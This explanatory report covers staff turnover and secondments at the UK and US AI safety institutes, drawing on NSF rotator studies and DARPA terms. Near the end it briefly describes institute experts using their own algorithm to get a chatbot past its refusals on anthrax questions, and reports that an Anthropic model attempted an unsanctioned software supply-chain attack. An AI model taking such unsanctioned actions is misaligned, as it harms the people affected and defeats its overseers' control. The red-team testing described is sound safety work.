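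The study included only academics who had won nothing from NSF in the five years before the rotator left. It matched departments on field, size and how often their members' work was cited, then matched individuals within those departments. The strictest comparison covered 431 people. Since none of them had recent NSF funding, the study compared how much each group raised in the five years after the rotator returned.

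Colleagues of a returning rotator each raised about $138,000 more than similar academics elsewhere, who raised an average of $69,000. The effect was stronger when the rotator had been at the university longer or worked on topics similar to the colleague's. Most of the increase came in the second and third years, which fits what rotators said in interviews about helping colleagues with their next few applications.

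In a later study, *The value of insiders as mentors*, Hoenen and Kolympiris (2020) found that newly hired assistant professors also won more money within two years of a rotator's return. They followed 210 new hires in 64 departments and compared them with three other groups, each of which helps to rule out a different explanation.

| Comparison group | People | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
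| New hires in departments with a rotator whose time there didn't overlap with the returned rotator's | 25 | The department was already better at winning grants |
| Academics with the same PhD supervisor who joined departments without a rotator | 104 | Departments with rotators hired stronger candidates |
| New hires in similar departments at the same university | 60 | The university gave its staff more help with grants |

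The new hires gained about $200,000 over the two years, nearly half the size of an average first NSF grant. But that figure comes from the comparison with the smallest group. The gain was smaller when Hoenen and Kolympiris compared people who had shared a PhD supervisor, which suggests that some of the $200,000 reflects differences between the candidates. The benefit came mostly from small and medium grants. A new hire with a returned rotator nearby was 57% more likely to win a grant above $250,000, but no more likely to win one above $1 million.

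### Knowledge or insider advantage?

Rotators might help their colleagues by teaching them to plan better research. They might also ask friends at NSF to support their colleagues, or the agency might unintentionally favour a former rotator's department. Kolympiris and colleagues tested for favouritism in several ways and found no sign of it.

Rotators' colleagues who already had NSF grants did not benefit, though they should have as well if NSF were doing favours. Grants that rotators' colleagues won in 2009 led to about as many publications and citations as other grants from that year. None of the colleagues in the study won money on a joint proposal with the rotator. When rotators moved to a different university after their time at NSF, a comparison of their old and new colleagues also gave no evidence of political influence.

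The interviews support a more ordinary explanation, which is that rotators helped their colleagues. Six of the ten colleagues without earlier NSF funding said a rotator had given them valuable help. Rotators read drafts, explained what reviewers wanted and pointed people towards funding they hadn't known about. In the later study, new hires did better if their rotator seemed helpful, judging by how warmly former PhD students thanked that rotator in their dissertations. The measure is ingenious but rough, since students have good reasons to thank even an unhelpful supervisor warmly.

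So favouritism probably isn't the main cause. But much of what rotators pass on is an insider advantage, because it is about what one agency likes to fund and how to present a proposal to it. NSF has a limited budget, so when a rotator's colleague wins a grant, someone at another university usually doesn't. The colleagues' grants were about as productive as other people's, so the public lost nothing, but the studies don't show that it gained anything. The researchers couldn't see rejected applications, so they couldn't check directly whether rotators' colleagues wrote better proposals or just more of them.

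For a university deciding whether to lend someone, this doesn't matter much. If five colleagues each raised $138,000 more, the university would bring in an extra $690,000 over five years, while paying 10% of a $300,000 annual package for two years would cost it $60,000. The $690,000 isn't profit, because the university has to do the research that the grants fund. The rotator's own research also suffers, at least for a while. Such figures would help a professor persuade a department head, but a loan to an AI institute wouldn't produce the same return unless the institute also gave out large grants.

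The gains for new hires faded after two years. The new hires may have been busy with the grants they had won, or the rotator's knowledge may have gone out of date as NSF's priorities changed. If knowledge of a grant agency can go out of date in two years, knowledge of how to test frontier models will probably do so faster.

### Short terms at DARPA

Temporary appointments are central to how DARPA works. It has roughly 100 programme managers, who come from universities, companies and other parts of government and typically stay for three to five years. A manager proposes a research programme, chooses which teams to fund, sets their targets and can stop funding a team that misses its targets.

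Supporters of this system think short terms bring in fresh ideas. A new manager arrives with recent knowledge of a field and has only a few years to achieve something with it, which discourages caution. The agency can also leave a field that has stopped producing results by hiring the next manager from a different one. And some people who would never join the government permanently will accept a four-year term with a large budget.

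DARPA funded the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet developed, and early work on stealth aircraft. These successes don't show that term limits were responsible, because DARPA also gives its managers unusual freedom to choose projects and can hire outside many of the ordinary federal rules. There is no otherwise identical agency with permanent managers to compare it with.

ARPA-E, a US government energy research agency modelled on DARPA, also appoints its programme directors for short terms. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied its funding decisions and found that programme directors tended to favour proposals on which the outside reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. This supports the idea that such agencies take more risks, but it doesn't show that short terms are the cause, because permanent directors with the same freedom to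 overrule reviewers might choose the same projects.

DARPA's managers also fund research that other people carry out. When a manager leaves, the university and company teams keep their laboratories, staff and contracts, though the next manager may lose interest in the programme. In a testing institute, the person who leaves may be the one who wrote the software and knows why it sometimes gives strange results. DARPA's experience therefore supports short terms for people who choose research questions or award grants, as Shahar Avin did at the UK institute, more than for the engineers who run the tests.

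### Specialist skills in the UK civil service

British auditors and MPs have documented the shortage of specialists better than what secondees achieve. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for a 2024 report on AI, and 70% of them described skills as a barrier to using it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half the jobs advertised in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled the year before.

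These findings are a reason to try borrowing staff, but they don't show that it works. They also cover the whole of government, where most AI jobs involve buying or building software for public services. The UK institute pays its technical staff more than most departments can and offers more unusual work, so it may find recruitment easier.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated in 2019 that staff turnover was costing the civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. Much of the turnover it was concerned about came from officials moving between government jobs, often because moving was the easiest way to get a pay rise. A secondee leaves for a different reason, but the team still has to train a replacement.

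The length of a secondment therefore matters a lot. If a researcher needs three months to learn an institute's tools and spends the last month handing work over, a 12-month secondment leaves eight months of full work, or two-thirds of the time, while a 24-month secondment leaves 20 months, or 83%. The three months are a guess, and an engineer who already knew the tools might need only a few weeks. Even then, the 12-month minimum the UK institute has set for some posts is short.

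### What is different about AI institutes

NSF could solve most of its pay problem by matching university salaries. Its 63 best-paid rotators averaged $224,000, while the Federation of American Scientists' figures imply that a senior researcher at an AI company is paid about $1 million. Universities needed some pressure to contribute 10%, whereas an AI company might happily pay the full salary of an engineer on loan. An institute would then have to ask what the company expected in return.

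NSF can also draw on far more employers than an AI safety institute can. Between 2004 and 2014 it borrowed nearly 800 people from around 400 institutions. It receives about 40,000 proposals a year, so a rotator with a conflict over one can pass it to a colleague and still have plenty to do. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an engineer on loan from one of them may have almost nothing left to test after excluding work that poses a conflict.

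The best-measured benefit of NSF's system is that rotators tell their colleagues what they learned after they return, as NSF wants them to. A professor returning from an AI institute could likewise teach students how to design a good evaluation, but an engineer returning to an AI company would have to keep much of what she had learned secret.

Testing tools also need constant attention, whereas a research grant can run for three years with little help from the person who approved it. A simulated network built to test one model's hacking skills may be too easy for the next model, so someone has to make it harder, fix whatever breaks and check that new results are comparable with the old ones. NSF's practice of pairing a rotator with a permanent colleague would help if that colleague could maintain the code as well as handle the administrative work.

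## How long do people stay, and what remains when they leave?

The UK institute's best-known leaders have stayed for about two or three years. The US centre has struggled to keep a director. In 2026 it lost one after four days and another after three months. The table covers senior people whose dates are reasonably clear.

| Person | Post | Served | Length | Next job | Apparent reason for leaving |
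|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal, UK | Research director, shared with Oxford | September 2023 to February 2025 or later | At least 17 months | Oxford professor; advises the institute | Unclear |
| Oliver Ilott, UK | Founding director, from the civil service | 2023 to August 2025 | About two years | Interim director general for AI | Promotion |
| Jade Leung, UK | Chief technology officer, from OpenAI | Autumn 2023 to September 2026 | About three years | Vice-chair of the institute; part-time Stanford fellow | Personal circumstances |
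| Geoffrey Irving, UK | Research director, then chief scientist, from Google DeepMind | April 2024 to mid-2026 | About two years | Founded a nonprofit; advises the institute | Family |
| Adam Beaumont, UK | Interim director, from the intelligence agency GCHQ | September 2025 to August 2026 | About 11 months | GCHQ | Interim post |
| Elizabeth Kelly, US | Director | February 2024 to February 2025 | About a year | Anthropic | Change of administration |
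| Rob Reich, US | Senior adviser, on loan from Stanford | April 2024 to January 2025 | Nine months | Stanford | End of the loan |
| Collin Burns, US | Director, from Anthropic | April 2026 | Four days | Unclear | Disputed, probably political |
| Chris Fall, US | Director | April to about July 2026 | Three months | Unclear | Temporary post, according to an official |

The UK institute has changed directors twice, but much of the knowledge stayed in government. Ilott was promoted to oversee the institute along with other AI policy, and he now leads the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* revealed Beaumont's arrival, and he later went back to GCHQ.

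Beaumont's successor, Henry de Zoete, had helped set up the institute while he was the prime minister's adviser on AI. He left government in July 2024 and took a fellowship at Oxford, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He returned as a part-time adviser in March 2026, as Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, and became director five months later.

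Nate Burnikell has been at the institute longer than any of the directors. He was head of safety at the 2023 taskforce, later led the institute's technical research teams, and became chief strategy officer in August 2026. The institute may have outlasted its parent department. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) calls the department "now scrapped", although the institute's website still names it.

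### Staff numbers

The UK institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May. Its total staff numbered about 250 in both August 2025 and the following spring, when it advertised for a Deputy Director, Talent & Operations, whose duties included retaining staff.

These totals don't show the turnover rate because they don't include the number of people who left. If the total stayed at 250, the institute could have had almost no arrivals or departures, or it could have replaced dozens of people. The institute also says it has "recruited over 100 technical staff", but that figure may include people who have since left.

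Two-year contracts make high turnover likely. If 100 technical staff each stayed for two years, the institute would have to hire 50 a year, or about one a week, to stay the same size. If they stayed for three years, it would need about 33. The Civil Service Commission listed 15 well-paid specialists as starting two-year appointments in 2025. Their terms end between April and October 2027. Some will probably get extensions or permanent jobs, but the institute could lose several experienced people within those six months.

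The US centre is so small, with slightly over 20 staff in 2025, that each departure takes away nearly 5% of them.

### Geoffrey Irving

Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, agreed in December 2023 to join the UK institute and started the following April. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and that few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice. He had also felt uneasy about safety work at companies because it can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer.

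In his first few days, he helped with the technical wording of the safety commitments for the Seoul AI summit. He then worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. The institute set up a safety case team soon after he arrived and later split it into several teams.

At first, about 80% of his technical advice was on safety cases. By the end, 20% was on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. That probably made him harder to replace. The institute could hire another specialist in safety cases, but a newcomer would take a long time to learn how all the teams' work fitted together.

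In May 2026, Irving announced that he was leaving for family reasons and returning to the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he called the institute his favourite job to date and said that the friction of working in government had in many ways decreased. He was trying to recruit his successor, so he had a reason to be positive, but nothing in his account suggests that pay or bureaucracy drove him out.

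The institute had announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, so in principle Irving could have kept his job after a move to California. But he also wanted to start a research organisation. He had joined the government expecting to give up technical safety research for policy advice, but found that much more good research could happen outside AI companies than he had thought.

His nonprofit launched as Sequent and is now called Resolution. Three of its seven founders came from the UK institute: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. More researchers from the institute's alignment team have joined them. Resolution is based in Berkeley but lets some staff work remotely from London, so a researcher at the institute could change employers without moving.

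Irving's family reasons don't explain why his colleagues followed him, and pay may have mattered more to them. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), although $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms", but not equity to match that at leading AI companies. The researchers may also have wanted to keep working together on the same problems.

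The alignment team had also run the Alignment Project, whose first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* said the next round would open that summer. The programme's home page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

The departures are an obvious possible cause, but the institute hasn't given a reason, and a change in budget or priorities could have had the same effect. It expects to offer other academic grants. The 60 existing projects already have their money, so their funding doesn't depend on Irving or his colleagues. But the institute also offered grant holders an expert from the alignment team to discuss ideas with, and that help is harder to provide after several experts have left.

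Irving's move may still be good for AI safety as a whole. Resolution plans to publish openly by default and to grow to between 40 and 80 people in two years. But it accepts that recruiting the same people as other organisations may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It also doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so other organisations, including the UK institute, would have to train the researchers it later hires.

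### Jade Leung and part-time ties

Leung had less time for the institute well before she left her full-time job there. From August 2025, she divided her time between her existing role as its chief technology officer and a new one as the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

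She is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre. Irving and Gal advise the institute, so it can still call on three of its five leaders from early 2025.

These ties are most useful when someone needs to know why the institute made a decision. If a company disputes a test result from 2025, Leung may remember what the two sides agreed before the test. Former leaders can also help with recruitment. Irving has offered to talk to people thinking of applying, who may trust him more than a current official because he no longer works there.

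Part-time advisers, however, can't do much of the daily work. They won't be there when a test fails the night before a model's release, and after a year they may not know the institute's current tools. Irving will at least do alignment research every day. Leung's knowledge of how ministers make decisions may stay useful longer than an engineer's knowledge of a particular model, but it will lose some value when the ministers change.

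Irving's new job also creates a conflict of interest. Resolution recruits from the same small group of people as the institute and could apply for its grants. The institute can manage this by keeping him out of hiring and grant decisions, but it then gets less advice on alignment grants, which he knows very well.

The Cabinet Office hasn't said how many days a week Leung will work for the institute, and Irving hasn't said how much advice he will give. A few days a month could preserve a lot of useful knowledge, far more than an occasional phone call would. De Zoete's case suggests that part-time work also makes it easier for people to return. He isn't a technical researcher, but Shahar Avin also returned to the institute, on a longer contract, after his secondment from Cambridge.

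### The US centre since January 2025

Kelly, the first director, resigned after President Trump took office and his administration made plans to restructure the institute. *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reported that her departure left the international network of AI safety institutes without a chair. The members elected Ilott chair in July 2025 for a term starting that November, but he moved to a new government job in August.

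At least three of the seven leaders listed in BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* have left: Kelly, Reich and Adam Russell. Reich and Russell were on loan from universities, so some turnover was planned.

In February 2025, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 employees who were still on probation. The plan was especially dangerous for the institute, which was only about a year old. The institute survived, but it isn't clear how many staff it lost.

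The rest of NIST shrank considerably. By early 2026 it had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Its Information Technology Laboratory had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. The centre reports directly to NIST's director, so the laboratory's figures may not include it.

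Another NIST programme, which tests encryption products before the government buys them, cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, according to its manager, David Hawes. He said it did so "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that the backlog would be much shorter if those people had stayed. The damage from losing needed staff can therefore be easy to miss, because output may still improve.

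Fall, who replaced Burns in April 2026, resigned three months later. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary". If that is true, the department chose a short-term director when the centre badly needed stability.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of the centre. He had joined NIST only on June 30 and was also running the rest of the agency. The department said it expected to name a permanent director for the centre within weeks.

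Around the time of Burns's removal, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help run the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

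The official said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI, so the three may go on leading the centre from their new jobs. If they do, test results could reach senior decision-makers faster. But if their new jobs are mostly policy work, a very small centre will have lost three of its most experienced people. Their names and new duties are not public.

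### Pay, politics and family

Nobody in the table is known to have left because of pay. Irving and Leung gave family or personal reasons, and politics is the best explanation for Kelly's and Burns's exits. Ilott got a promotion. Reich's loan and Beaumont's interim post were meant to be short.

Pay may still matter more than these cases suggest. People often have several reasons for leaving, and money is an awkward one to give publicly. Kelly might have stayed under a different president, but she then joined Anthropic, which probably pays much more than the government. The table also leaves out ordinary engineers, whose departures rarely make the news and who may have the strongest reason to compare their salaries with what companies pay.

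The few staff below senior leadership whose departures are public went to nonprofits. Brigit Goebelbecker worked on the UK institute's strategy for two years and left to run a foundation, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. Tom Reed, who had tested unreleased models there, went to a think tank and now hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Moves to AI companies may be underrepresented, because nonprofits tend to announce new staff, while an AI company that hires 20 engineers in a month probably won't announce each one.

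What an institute can do about a departure depends on its cause. A higher salary might keep an engineer who has an offer from a company, but it wouldn't have saved Burns's job. Departures for family reasons are harder to plan for, though they usually allow time for a handover. Irving was able to publish his reflections, encourage people to apply for his job and agree to stay on as an adviser, whereas Burns had barely started before losing the job.

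### Does turnover drain skill or spread it?

Some people see turnover as a loss of skills that the government can barely afford. Others think turnover is the purpose of temporary posts, because people who leave take what they learned to other organisations and make room for newcomers with fresher knowledge. The British and American governments evidently see some value in moving staff, since their institutes agreed in April 2024 to enable transfers of experts and the two countries again promised in 2025 to exchange staff.

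Both views can be right about Irving's departure. His work at the institute will probably make Resolution better, but the alignment team has to manage without him. How much the institute loses depends on what he and his colleagues left behind.

Testing software is the easiest thing to leave behind. In April 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, a free program for running tests on AI models. It sends tasks to a model, lets the model use tools such as a web browser, and can have a second model mark the answers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that several other national institutes and independent testers now use it, including some in the United States.

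Outside users make the software less dependent on any one engineer because they can report faults, add features and learn how the code works. The institute later released dozens of ready-made tests, and in June 2026 it published more of its research software in an engineering playbook. But it can't share tests based on classified information, and a public test may become useless if companies train their models on it. The institute still has to keep people who understand its private tests.

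Written methods also remain when researchers leave, and the UK institute has published many of them since it first described its approach in February 2024. It has also built an internal chatbot that answers staff questions about how the institute works. These resources help new employees learn how the institute normally runs a test, but they are less useful when a model behaves unexpectedly.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax when reporters visited in May 2026. They asked in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm of their own. The algorithm will still be there if all four resign, but their sense of which questions are worth trying is much harder to write down. Resolution similarly argues that researchers in general learn to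 choose good experiments through long experience and close mentoring.

The institute seems to have kept some of this judgement. In October 2026, months after Irving announced his departure, it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack. The institute could evidently still do alignment work on a difficult and urgent case, though outsiders can't tell whether Irving's team would have done it better or faster.

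Agreements with companies have also outlasted the people who first arranged them. The UK institute expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026, both after Ilott had left. The US centre still lists voluntary partnerships with leading companies, despite its changes of director.

These agreements are fragile because the UK institute has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026, the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Keeping every member of staff would not have prevented this. Good personal relations with companies may help in such a dispute, but they can't replace legal power.

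Junior staff are harder to keep than anything else a senior researcher leaves behind. Irving described the institute as a place where people early in their careers could get excellent mentoring while doing advanced research. If they stay, they can take over from their mentors and train the next group. But the people a leader has trained are also the most likely to follow that leader out, as some of the alignment team did. The institute can promote from within, as it did with Burnikell, but he came from the civil service and runs strategy, so he can't fill Irving's technical role.

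Turnover looks more like healthy rotation in Britain than in the United States, mainly because the UK institute can replace people who leave. It was taking applications for its Misuse Red Team until 30 September 2026. By then the US centre had stopped hiring, though it still had 17 tasks from the president's AI Action Plan. Anyone who left it that autumn would have had no new employee to hand their work to.
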